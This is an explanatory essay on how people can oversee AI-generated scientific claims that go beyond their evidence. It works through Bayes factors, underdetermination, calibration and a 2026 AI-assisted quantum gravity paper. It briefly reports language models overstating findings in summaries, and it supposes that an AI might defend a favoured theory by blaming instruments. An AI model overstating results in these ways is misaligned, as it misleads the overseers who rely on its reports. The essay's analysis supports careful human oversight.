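# Overseeing AI scientific claims that go beyond the experimental evidence

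## What does it mean for a scientific claim to outrun its evidence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in most stages of scientific work. They search the literature, propose hypotheses, write code to analyse data and draft papers. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), a paper in favour of developing such systems, points to fields like cosmology and genetics, where the number of possible models is enormous and AI can generate many candidates and compare them with existing data. Physical experiments can remain the slow step. Using AI to write hypotheses does not make cell cultures grow faster, for example, so theories can accumulate faster than experiments can decide between them.

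Somebody has to decide what to do with a theory before it has been tested. A journal editor accepts or rejects the paper, a funding agency chooses which instrument to pay for, and a health ministry may have to act before the decisive result comes in. Here, "overseer" means any person or body that must decide whether to believe, publish, fund or act on an AI's scientific claim.

A theory is a set of statements about how some part of the world works, and it covers more than anyone has observed. A prediction is a statement, derived from the theory, about what people will observe under given conditions. Evidence is what they did observe, together with the conditions. No theory yields predictions without auxiliary assumptions, which are beliefs from outside the theory. To predict where a star's image will fall on a photographic plate, for example, an astronomer needs a theory of light and also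 some beliefs about the telescope, the plate and the air above them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that when a prediction fails, the mistake may lie in one of these assumptions rather than in the theory.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Evidence usually makes one theory somewhat more probable relative to another, and rarely proves or refutes a theory outright. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change.

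The rule needs four terms. The prior is the probability that someone gives to a theory before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability that the theory gives to the evidence. (It is easy to misread: a likelihood of 0.8 means that the data were to be expected if the theory is true, and does not mean that the theory is 80% likely to be true.) The Bayes factor is one theory's likelihood divided by another's. For theories A and B and evidence E, the rule in its odds form is

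$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

or, in the words of Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, a review of the method for statisticians, posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds.

Suppose an AI proposes theory A to explain a set of measurements, and theory B is the only rival. Before looking at the measurements, the AI favours A at odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. Both theories give the measurements a probability of 0.8, so the Bayes factor is 0.8/0.8 = 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. The AI can now report, with correct arithmetic, that theory A is 75% likely to be true in light of the data, even though the 75% comes entirely from its starting opinion. University of Dundee's *Updating odds* makes the general point that evidence supporting two propositions equally should leave the odds between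 them unchanged.

The factor would still be 1 if both theories had fit the data better and given them a probability of 0.99. More data of the same sort would not change it either, because the factors from independent experiments multiply, and a hundred factors of 1 multiply to 1. A report that theory A "explains all the existing data" is therefore not a reason for the 75%, though it sounds like one.

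Suppose a second AI starts with odds of 1:3 for A over B. After the same measurements, it reports a 25% probability for A. Then someone makes a new measurement, whose result has a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true, so the Bayes factor is 9. The first AI's odds rise from 3:1 to 27:1, or about 96%, and the second AI's rise from 1:3 to 3:1, or 75%. The first AI therefore reported 75% before the new measurement, with no evidence that separated A from B, while the second reports 75% after it, with substantial evidence for A. An overseer can distinguish these reports by seeing the prior odds and the Bayes factor separately, but not from the posterior alone. The overseer can also replace the AI's prior with a different one, since, as Kass and Raftery note, the same factor applies whatever the prior was.

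None of this makes the prior a whim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists considerations that can properly go into it: how simple the theory is, whether it is ad hoc, whether it offers a reasonable causal mechanism and, in a medical diagnosis, how common each disease is among people like the patient. Bayesians do disagree about how much freedom a prior allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a subjective party, which permits any starting probabilities that are consistent with one another, and an objective party, which also wants them roughly even unless there is a reason for something else. By the objective standard an AI with no reason to prefer A should have started at 1 to 1 and reported 50%. By the subjective standard 3 to 1 breaks no rule. Either way the overseer should ask what the 3 to 1 rests on, because when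 the Bayes factor is 1 there is nothing else to ask about. (The 75% also assumes that A or B is true. If some third theory is possible, 75% is a ceiling.)

### Four ways to outrun the evidence

A claim outruns its evidence when someone asserts it with more confidence, or in stronger words, than the evidence supports. This can happen in four ways, which call for different responses.

Sometimes a feasible test exists and nobody has run it. Einstein predicted in 1911 that the Sun deflects light, and astronomers first observed the effect during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. The response is to run the test and keep the odds near the prior until the result comes in. With AI, the test may go unrun because nobody has worked out what it is. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, cites a benchmark in which models given only a topic and a research question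 produced hypotheses that drifted away from the conclusion of the actual research. The hypotheses came closer only as the models received more details of the experiment. The survey infers that an AI often cannot identify which experiment would separate its hypothesis from the rivals until someone has given it much of the design. This reads slightly more into the benchmark than it shows, since a model could guess the wrong conclusion and still be able to design a test of it. But the inference fits the survey's observation that current systems usually omit basic parts of a sound test, such as working out how much data it needs.

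In other cases, people know what they would like to measure, but no present instrument can measure it. Theories of quantum gravity are the standard example, including the one Chandrasekaran (2026) proposed in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. Physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than the largest particle collider reaches. Better instruments or a more clever, indirect test may eventually help. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but they were not directly detected until 2015. Philosophers call the choice between theories underdetermined when the evidence does not settle which to believe, and transiently underdetermined when later evidence could settle it. Scientists are in that position both when nobody has run a test and when nobody can yet run it. Until the test is run, an overseer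 has to rely entirely on the prior, for months or years in the first case and perhaps for a working lifetime in the second.

Rival theories can also be empirically equivalent, meaning that they agree on every possible observation. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction, so no measurement could favour one version over the other. The Bayes factor between them is 1 for any possible evidence, which leaves an AI's starting odds unchanged. Philosophers dispute how many serious theories have rivals of this kind. This case is the least troublesome for an overseer who only needs to act, because a satellite launched on either assumption will reach the same orbit. But an AI that declares one version true is making a claim that no observation could support over its rival.

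Finally, a claim can be worded more strongly than its evidence supports even when the test went well. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that uses AI to plan the making of inorganic powders. Their later *Author Correction* explains that "novel" meant new to the system's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and replaces "novel materials" in the title with "inorganic materials". They also rechecked the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes they had reported, while the other four were inconclusive. Most of the chemistry held up, but "novel", the word in the title that a reader would remember, claimed too much.

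The A-Lab case shows why it helps to distinguish a hypothesis from the claims people make about it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) builds its framework on this distinction. Suppose an AI proposes a hypothesis about the mechanism of a disease. One could claim that the AI proposed a mechanism worth testing, that the mechanism was supported in certain cell lines under certain laboratory conditions, that it establishes a general principle of the disease, or even that the AI has discovered a clinically validated therapy. The hypothesis is the same in each case, but each claim needs more evidence than the one before. The licensed claim is the strongest one that the evidence so far supports. Li adds that a title, figure or press release can suggest more than any sentence in the paper asserts, so checking the sentences one by one is not enough.

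In terms of Bayes' rule, the experiment raised the odds of a narrow statement, but the writer applied that increase to a broad one. Language models are prone to this error. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts behind them. Most of the models generalized more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison with summaries by people, the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalization. These models date from early 2025 or before, and their successors may do better, although the newer models in the study tended to do worse. Summarizing someone else's paper is also a different task from reporting one's own result, but an AI writing up its own findings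 could make the same error, going from "the drug helped the patients in this trial" to "the drug helps patients".

### Why a mathematical proof is different

AI systems also produce mathematics, which is far easier to oversee. A proof is a chain of steps from accepted starting points to a conclusion, and each step either follows from what came before or does not. When a proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step. Lean's developers call the part of the program that does the checking its trusted kernel, and they keep it small so that people have little code to take on trust. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor or an AI wrote it. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, suggests that mathematicians value it most for letting them work with people they have never met.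 Lean's checking also lets them use proofs from an AI whose reasoning they have no other grounds to trust. People still have to read the theorem as it is written in Lean and make sure it is the one they meant.

A proof checker such as Lean cannot establish that a theory of the world is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on inductive logic, true premises guarantee the conclusion of a valid deductive argument, while evidence supports a theory only to some degree. A computer can check the derivation that leads from a theory to its predictions, which removes one source of error, but it cannot check whether the premises are true. Lean could verify every step from Newton's laws to an orbit for Mercury, and Mercury would still depart from that orbit, as astronomers found well before general relativity accounted for the discrepancy.

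Ruling out rival hypotheses does not prove the remaining one either. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on underdetermination, observed that if one of two contradictory theorems in geometry is false, the other must be true. Two hypotheses in physics are seldom related in this way. Duhem gave the example of light, which might be a stream of particles or a wave in a medium, but might also be something else. Refuting one physical theory therefore leaves an unknown number of alternatives.

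A claim can outrun its evidence when a theory's support so far is mathematical. If an AI derives a known result from a new theory and a computer confirms the derivation, the justified claim is that the result follows from the theory's assumptions. Reproducing a known result can also be evidence for the theory when rival theories fail to reproduce it, because the Bayes factor is then above 1. If the rivals reproduce it equally well, the Bayes factor is 1, even if the proof is flawless.

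### Calibration

Since a theory of the world never earns a kernel's yes or no, the overseer is left with a probability and needs to know whether such probabilities deserve trust. The basic test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at 70%. In the same way, about 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated AI gives 70% turn out to be true. (Li uses "calibration" for something else, the fitting of a claim's wording to its evidence. An AI could be good at one and bad at the other.)

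Calibration is a property of a whole record of claims. If an AI gives a theory a 70% chance of being true and the theory proves false, that one result shows almost nothing about the AI's calibration. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning will be perfectly calibrated over the years, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

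The 75% that the AI reported for theory A was only a starting opinion, but a track record can make such an opinion informative. Suppose the AI has given its favoured theory a 75% chance in several hundred earlier disputes, before any evidence could separate the rivals, and that theory later proved right in about three quarters of them. An overseer would then be foolish to ignore the AI's figure. Without that record, the overseer has no comparable reason to prefer it to anyone else's hunch. But a record needs outcomes. Feasible tests eventually supply them for some disputes, but there are none yet for disputes that no present instrument can settle, and there never will be any for disputes between empirically equivalent theories. An AI's record therefore always comes from claims that people could check, and its relevance to claims they cannot check needs a separate argument.

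## What untested theories have AI systems helped to produce?

The clearest recent case is the theory of quantum gravity mentioned above. Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford University, posted it on 25 November 2026 on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before peer review. He had developed several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Two of the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, shared the paper online. A day later Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who works on a competing approach to gravity, published a critique.

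### What the theory proposes

Einstein's general relativity treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime. The usual way to turn it into a quantum theory is to assume a fixed spacetime and add small ripples, whose quanta are called gravitons. Physicists then calculate amplitudes, which determine the probability of each process, as a series in powers of Newton's constant G. Some terms come out infinite, and no finite set of corrections removes all the infinities.

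Chandrasekaran does not use the fixed spacetime. His basic region is a causal diamond, which is defined by two events, one later than the other. It contains every point that a signal from the earlier event can reach in time for another signal to travel from there to the later event. Two light cones bound the region, one opening forward from the earlier event and one opening backward from the later event.

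Nobody can choose the starting state of a gravitational field entirely at will, because some of Einstein's equations, known as constraints, restrict it. On a light cone the constraints become simple enough to solve exactly. Chandrasekaran solves them, keeps the quantities that remain free and quantizes those. Classical mechanics assigns to any two quantities A and B a third, their Poisson bracket {A, B}. The standard recipe replaces A and B with operators, for which the order of multiplication matters, and sets the difference between the two orders by the rule

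$$\hat A\hat B-\hat B\hat A=i\hbar\,\widehat{\{A,B\}}$$

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the size of quantum effects. He then joins neighbouring diamonds by summing over all the quantum states on the boundary they share, so that amplitudes for small regions combine into amplitudes for larger ones.

### The checks in the paper

One check is an amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and annihilate on a light cone. Chandrasekaran gets a finite answer, although expanding in powers of G at the start would have given an infinite one. A much simpler integral, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen:

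$$\int_1^\infty \frac{dx}{x(1+Gx)}=\ln\frac{1+G}{G}$$

For any positive G, the right-hand side is finite (about 4.6 when G is 0.01). But expanding the integrand in powers of G before integrating gives a first term of 1/x, whose integral from 1 to infinity is infinite. The infinity comes from doing the steps in the wrong order. If Chandrasekaran's calculation is right, at least one infinity in the usual method has the same cause.

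The next check is the entropy of a black hole, which measures how many microscopic states the black hole could be in. Physicists expect it to have the form

$$S=\frac{A}{4G\hbar}+\gamma\ln A+\dots$$

where A is the area of the black hole's surface, in suitable units. The first term is a formula due to Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking, and the second is a small quantum correction. Chandrasekaran derives the first term. For large non-rotating black holes he also finds the same coefficient γ that the physicist Ashoke Sen had earlier calculated by another method.

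Finally, a quantum theory of gravity should turn into general relativity when quantum effects are small. Chandrasekaran starts from a quantum state sharply peaked around one smooth spacetime and lets ħ shrink towards zero. The average values then follow a classical path. Since shifting the fields inside the region leaves the amplitude unchanged, that path must satisfy Einstein's equations. At the next order, quantum fluctuations of gravity act as a source of gravity. He derives the corrected equation.

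Nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so the second check only compares a theoretical calculation with other theoretical calculations. The third does draw on observation, because a theory that contains general relativity inherits its success with planetary orbits and bent starlight. But string theory, the best-known rival, also reproduces general relativity at long wavelengths, as Chandrasekaran notes, so those observations give an overseer almost no reason to prefer either theory (a Bayes factor of about 1). Failing the third check rules a theory out, but passing it only makes the theory one of several candidates. Passing is still difficult, and loop quantum gravity, another well-developed approach, has not yet done so.

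### What the human and the AI each did

In the acknowledgements, Chandrasekaran, the only author, describes a "detailed, back and forth collaboration" with GPT-6 Astra over many months, which produced "several of the calculations and proofs". The collaboration used about 400 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and OpenAI provided the computing power. He also thanks his "OpenAI colleagues". Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that he works both at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team.

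The paper discloses nothing else about the division of labour. As Faisal points out, it does not identify which steps came from the model, and the acknowledgements do not credit the model with the central idea. Some readers online claimed much more. One announced that AI had discovered the grand unified theory, according to 虎嗅's Chinese article *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* ("Mathematics has already fallen to AI; how much longer can physics hold out?", 2026). The paper's theory covers gravity in empty space, not the other forces of nature that a grand unified theory would cover.

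Chandrasekaran did not mark which steps came from the model, so a referee could not check those first or look up how often the model gets steps of that kind right.

### Oppenheim's critique

Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and thinks the classical part of the paper, which solves the constraints on light cones, looks sound. His objections concern the quantum theory. The recipe for quantizing is ambiguous because AB and BA are equal in classical physics but can differ in quantum physics, so different choices of order lead to different theories. There is also more than one way to solve the constraints before quantizing, and he expects the quantum behaviour to depend on the choice. He also has good reason to doubt that the result would agree with quantizing first and imposing the constraints afterwards, a comparison the paper does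 not make.

He then proposes some quick checks for any candidate theory of quantum gravity, and argues that this one fails them.

- **Does it get the right black hole entropy by counting microscopic states?** Oppenheim says the paper uses an older, indirect argument instead of a count. The argument requires a region of spacetime to have a finite number of independent quantum states, and the proof of that assumes that a quantity called the trace is finite. This trace adds 1 for each independent state, so assuming that it is finite amounts to assuming the conclusion.
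- **Is it diffeomorphism invariant?** In general relativity the physics does not depend on how one labels the points of spacetime, and a quantum version should keep this property. Oppenheim says the paper imposes it as an axiom, without showing that the axioms are consistent or that any theory satisfies them. (Chandrasekaran does argue in an appendix that his starting version of general relativity satisfies a set of axioms for amplitudes. Specialists will have to judge whether that goes any way towards meeting the objection.)
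- **Does it reduce to general relativity?** The argument for this relies on a Hamiltonian operator, the quantum version of the energy, which determines how states change over time. Oppenheim says the paper never constructs one. The operator appears in the first equation of the derivation, so this would be a serious gap.

To be more certain, Oppenheim also used a "swarm" of AI referees, running on Anthropic's model Claude, to list the known obstacles to this way of quantizing gravity and judge the paper against each. They listed 21. By their count, the paper solves one minor obstacle with a standard trick, sidesteps 7, gets past 6 by assumption and does not mention the other 7. Oppenheim published the referees' work so that others could check it, and says he has not checked every detail himself.

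The count is weaker evidence than it looks. Some obstacles matter more than others, and sidestepping one can be legitimate if the old difficulty doesn't arise in the new approach. Referees running on the same model may also share its mistakes. The three specific objections are more useful because a specialist can check the relevant pages to see whether Oppenheim is right. Such a check matters because both men have a stake in the dispute. Chandrasekaran works for the company whose model he used, and Oppenheim has a rival theory.

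Faisal describes physicists as divided over the paper. Its acknowledgements thank well-known theorists, including Juan Maldacena and Andrew Strominger, for discussions and comments on the draft. Experts had engaged with the work before it appeared, but the acknowledgements do not show whether they agree with it.

### If every gap were closed

Oppenheim's critique concerns only the argument. If Chandrasekaran used another few hundred million tokens to construct the missing operator, prove rather than assume that the number of states is finite, and satisfy every referee, he would have a consistent quantum theory of gravity in empty space, but still no observation that favours it over other consistent theories. Faisal notes that the paper presents no experimental test and leaves out matter, so the theory cannot yet describe a detector or predict what one would record.

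An example with invented numbers shows why an overseer should keep the two problems apart. Suppose the overseer gives the construction a 10% chance of being sound and, if it is sound, a 20% chance of describing the real world, because other candidates would be about as good. The probability that the theory is true is then 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. A perfect proof of soundness would raise that probability to 20%. The theory would still probably be false, and further checking of the derivation could not raise the probability any higher.

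AI speeds up the first kind of progress much more than the second. As models improve, papers like this one should contain fewer gaps, or at least fewer that a critic can find in a day. Oppenheim warns that the flaws in the next one may be harder to find. Refereeing will then eliminate fewer candidates, so the decision will depend more on the number that refereeing cannot change.

### Where physicists can check the answer

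AI systems do very well on questions in theoretical physics that have definite answers. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a test that the Bengaluru physicist Suvrat Raju created with colleagues. Models might have memorized anything already on the internet, so the team asked other physicists for unpublished results. Each problem would take a leading expert about a day. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60% of the problems. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%.

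Raju's team then gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the humans had made the mistakes. It was right in all but one case, which brought its score to 49 out of 50. The remaining problem was something of a trick question. Each correct answer came from a single prompt and cost an average of less than $3 in computing. Raju does not plan a second version, because people had already given him the hardest problems they could.

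The corrections are the most interesting part for an overseer because the experts, who had disagreed with the model, could follow its calculations and see that they were correct. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, had written one of the faulty answers, and he now sends Astra one of his old papers each day to check for errors. But every problem in the test was about what follows from a given theory. A model that does well on such problems can be trusted to derive a theory's predictions, which is the work needed to obtain likelihoods, but its score doesn't measure how well it picks the right theory.

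OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory is a larger example. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first theory of this type in 1954, and physicists use one such theory to describe the gluons that carry the strong nuclear force. Experiments have supported that theory for decades, but nobody had proved that its equations define a mathematically consistent quantum theory. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved this for four-dimensional spacetime. The result is half of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* (Lausson, 2026) reported that at first only five physicists could read the proof. They formed a review committee under David Gross, a Nobel laureate.

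The proof runs to 1,147 pages. A computer could check the version written in Lean, but the committee had to find out what it proved. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026) were comparing its definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on. They concluded that a short, fixed delay before release is useful because the material can then come out with an account of what it does and does not establish.

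Even with a computer checking every line, experts took about a month to confirm that the proved result was the one announced. Physicists admired the technique, but their response was muted because they had long taken the result for granted. Even with a proof, Chandrasekaran's theory would lack the experimental support that Yang–Mills theory already had.

Laboratory experiments leave data that can be checked again, as the X-ray patterns could be when the A-Lab team had to correct its 2023 paper. Li suggests that a scientific report should state the claim its evidence supports and, next to it, a stronger claim that the evidence does not support. For a self-driving laboratory, the supported claim might be that it made its targets by the stated criteria, and the unsupported one that the products are new to science. Chandrasekaran's abstract opens with "We propose", which is suitably modest. To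 follow Li's suggestion, it could add that no observation yet favours the proposal over its rivals.

### No certificate for quantum gravity

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, says AI succeeded early in mathematics and programming because both fields have self-contained ways to check an answer, which training AI models also depends on. Daniel Harlow, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says nobody can provide a machine-checked certificate for the theory of quantum gravity because it is unclear what the rules would be. 虎嗅 reports both remarks. Mathematicians know what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to show, but physicists have no agreed list of statements that would make a theory of quantum gravity the right one. Oppenheim's checks are an attempt to write part of that list. Even a complete list would not show which of the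 theories that meet it describes our universe.

An experiment could settle the matter, but a collider powerful enough for a direct test would have a radius of hundreds of light years if built with present technology, according to 虎嗅. Physicists have proposed laboratory tests of the narrower question of whether gravity is quantum at all. Karch attributes the problem to a shortage of experiments rather than ideas. By a common estimate, string theory alone allows 10<sup>500</sup> different universes, and nobody knows whether ours is among them.

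Some physicists Aaronson knows think physics is only 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, expects AI to do most of the creative steps and write whole papers on its own by the summer of 2027. He may well be right, but his forecast covers only how fast AI will produce theories. If it comes true, the shortage of experiments will matter more.

From January to October 2026, arXiv's section for high-energy theory, the part of physics that includes quantum gravity, received about 30% more papers than in the same months of 2025. In the previous twenty years, according to 虎嗅, annual growth had never exceeded 8%. The figure includes both new theories and calculations within old ones, and it does not show how many of the papers involved AI, though physicists report using it heavily. Schwartz runs hundreds of agents at once. He thinks that many of the new papers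 are badly written but that their science is probably solid, though nobody can be sure because nobody has time to read them all.

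## Can several theories fit the same evidence equally well?

Physicists have many candidate theories of quantum gravity but almost no data, so they cannot tell which is correct. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether sciences with plenty of data have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. That rules out six oranges, but one orange and eight apples would fit, and so would two oranges and six apples. Learning that the bag holds seven pieces of fruit would settle the matter, because it must then contain three oranges and four apples. Philosophers disagree about how often science is in this position and whether another fact always helps.

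### What a failed prediction refutes

Every prediction relies on auxiliary assumptions as well as the theory being tested, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers call this holist underdetermination and usually cite Duhem for it.

Duhem's main example was an experiment by the physicist Léon Foucault. If light is a stream of particles, as Newton thought, it should travel faster in water than in air, while if it is a wave, it should travel faster in air. Foucault found that it travels faster in air, and many physicists took this to refute the particle theory. Duhem argued that the experiment had refuted, as a whole, the set of assumptions Newton's followers used to calculate the speed, including assumptions about how matter acts on the particles. He thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's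 result if they had cared to.

Astronomers have faced the same choice. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they tried the same thing and postulated a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet exists, and the error was in Newton's theory.

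Bayes' rule can divide the blame, given some priors. Suppose an overseer gives theory T a probability of 90% and gives an auxiliary assumption A, that the instrument works properly, 60%. The two are independent. If both are true, the observed result E is impossible, and otherwise it has a probability of 0.5. The 0.5 cancels out, leaving

$$P(T\mid E)=\frac{0.9\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.6+0.1\times0.4}=\frac{0.36}{0.46}\approx0.78$$

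The theory's probability drops from 90% to 78%, while the probability of the assumption about the instrument drops from 60% to 13%. If the overseer had been 99% confident in the instrument, the same result would have cut the theory's probability to about 8%. An AI defending its favourite theory can nearly always find an instrument to blame, so the overseer should get the AI's probabilities for the auxiliary assumptions before the experiment.

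In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He pictured our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street and then sees none could give up the belief, or could decide that they are on another street or are hallucinating. Quine argued that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. He thought even the laws of logic were open to revision.

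The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that Quine had shown only what people can do, not what it is reasonable to do. Nobody has given a good argument that every way of saving a belief is equally reasonable. According to the encyclopedia's article, this reply is too quick, because Quine counted the standards of reasonable belief as part of the web, so they can be revised too. An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute. If Quine is right, his point applies equally to an AI's theory of gravity and to a bus timetable, so it gives no reason to trust one less than the other.

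### Rivals that make the same predictions

Even when no prediction has failed, evidence that supports one theory may support another equally well. This is contrastive underdetermination. Curves give the simplest illustration. The line y = x passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), but so does

$$y=x+c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 3 + 6c. A measurement there would eliminate every curve in this family except the line, but a longer formula of the same type would fit all four points. However many points there are, infinitely many curves pass through them.

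Scientists seldom choose theories by drawing curves through points, so this does not show that real theories have serious rivals. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a better example in 1980, the Newtonian universe that could be at rest or moving steadily. No observation can distinguish the two cases. Adding a constant velocity v to everything changes a body's position from x(t) to x(t) + vt. Newton's law of motion involves only acceleration, which stays the same. His law of gravity involves only the distances between bodies, which also stay the same.

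Van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that one can accept a theory without believing what it says about things that can't be observed. His critics replied that believing a theory is right about everything observable also goes beyond the evidence, since it covers observations nobody has made yet. He agreed, but thought this was the smallest risk one could take and still make full use of a theory.

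One of two replies that Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave to the general worry in 1991 is that empirical equivalence can be temporary. New instruments make new things observable and auxiliary assumptions change, so theories that agree on every observation today may disagree later. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, mentions two theories of heat, one that made no use of molecules and one that explained heat by their motion. The second theory allows a kettle on a fire to freeze, but with a probability so small that nobody will ever see it happen. The two theories might have seemed impossible to tell apart by observation, but physicists later found differences elsewhere, such as in the jitter of tiny grains suspended in water.

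Their second reply is that evidence can support a theory without being one of its predictions. Suppose two accounts of how a drug works predict the same result in every possible trial of that drug. One of them follows from a general theory of a cell receptor, which also predicts what an unrelated drug will do. If the unrelated drug behaves as predicted, the result supports both the general theory and the account that follows from it. In Bayesian terms, the result is more probable if that account is true than if its rival is, so the Bayes factor is above 1.

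Defenders of underdetermination can answer by comparing whole systems of belief, including all the auxiliary assumptions, instead of single theories. They can also say that a theory need only have some equivalent rival at any given time, not always the same one. But both answers work only if there is a steady supply of equivalent rivals, and examples like van Fraassen's are too few to show that there is.

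Norton objects that the general thesis relies on a poor account of evidence, in which all theories that imply the evidence are equally supported by it. A theory that the world began in 4004 BC, complete with its fossils, would then be as well supported as ordinary geology. But the fossils are evidence for definite dates for the geological eras, and nothing in them favors a creation in 4004 BC over one at a later date. Better accounts also require, for example, that the evidence would have been unlikely if the theory were false. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a large difference between the groups would be unlikely unless the drug worked.

 

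In Bayesian terms, the 4004 BC theory fails because its prior is so low. A recent creation could have come with countless other sets of fossils, or with none, so the version with exactly these fossils gets only a tiny share of the prior for recent creation. That version and geology predict the same observations, so only their priors can separate them, as Norton accepts for any such pair. The objection is therefore enough to reject contrived rivals, but it helps less when both theories have reasonably high priors.

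Norton also objects to the examples of theories that agree on every possible observation. Proving that two theories agree this way requires a manageable description of what each implies, and that description will normally use the theory's own central concepts. A proof short enough for a journal article must then translate one theory's concepts into the other's. If the translation is complete, the two are probably the same theory in different notation, as physicists concluded about the two versions of quantum mechanics from the 1920s. Anything that does not translate, such as Newton's absolute rest, plays no part in the predictions and may not correspond to anything in the world.

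*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025) describes a small example in which neural networks learned theories from standard physics problems. On textbook mechanics, they settled on either a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian description, which physicists routinely translate into each other. An overseer could easily have mistaken this difference for a disagreement about the world. Only the Lagrangian description generalized to non-standard problems, so for these networks the choice mattered once the problems changed, much as Laudan and Leplin would expect.

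Norton claims only that pairs of theories that fit the same evidence equally well may be variants of one theory, and no one has to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* add that we may not be able to find a version that keeps what the rival theories share and drops the rest.

### Rivals made to order

Some philosophers have tried to prove that every theory has equivalent rivals by giving a general method for constructing them. André Kukla's method starts from any theory T. One rival is that everything observable happens as T predicts, but T is false. Another is that T is true of the world when someone is observing it, but the world behaves differently when nobody is.

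Kyle Stanford, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's article, thinks these rivals pose no special problem for science. Some resemble Descartes's hypothesis that a demon deceives us about everything, and would cast as much doubt on whether tables exist as on whether electrons do. More modest ones, like van Fraassen's, take a particular theory and add a claim that, according to the theory itself, nobody could test. Scientists can drop the added claim, and even someone who believed the wrong version would be right about nearly everything else.

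This matters more now that an AI can generate a thousand such rivals on request. A long list of them is no reason to doubt a theory, and an AI does little to support a theory by refuting many of them.

A few examples are harder to dismiss. The philosopher John Earman points out that general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that no observer could tell apart, even one who lived forever. Most philosophers reply that the convincing cases all come from highly mathematical physics and show little about the rest of science. Their reply should reassure someone overseeing AI claims in biology or chemistry more than someone overseeing claims in quantum gravity.

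For most practical decisions, then, the important form is transient underdetermination, which can last a long time. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, gives the example of the particle and wave theories of light, which both explained effects such as refraction from the seventeenth century on. In the nineteenth century, the white spot experiment favoured the wave theory by confirming its prediction that the shadow of a small disc would have a bright spot at its centre. Stanford argues that science keeps returning to this position, often because of rival theories that nobody has thought of yet.

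### Can theoretical virtues break a tie?

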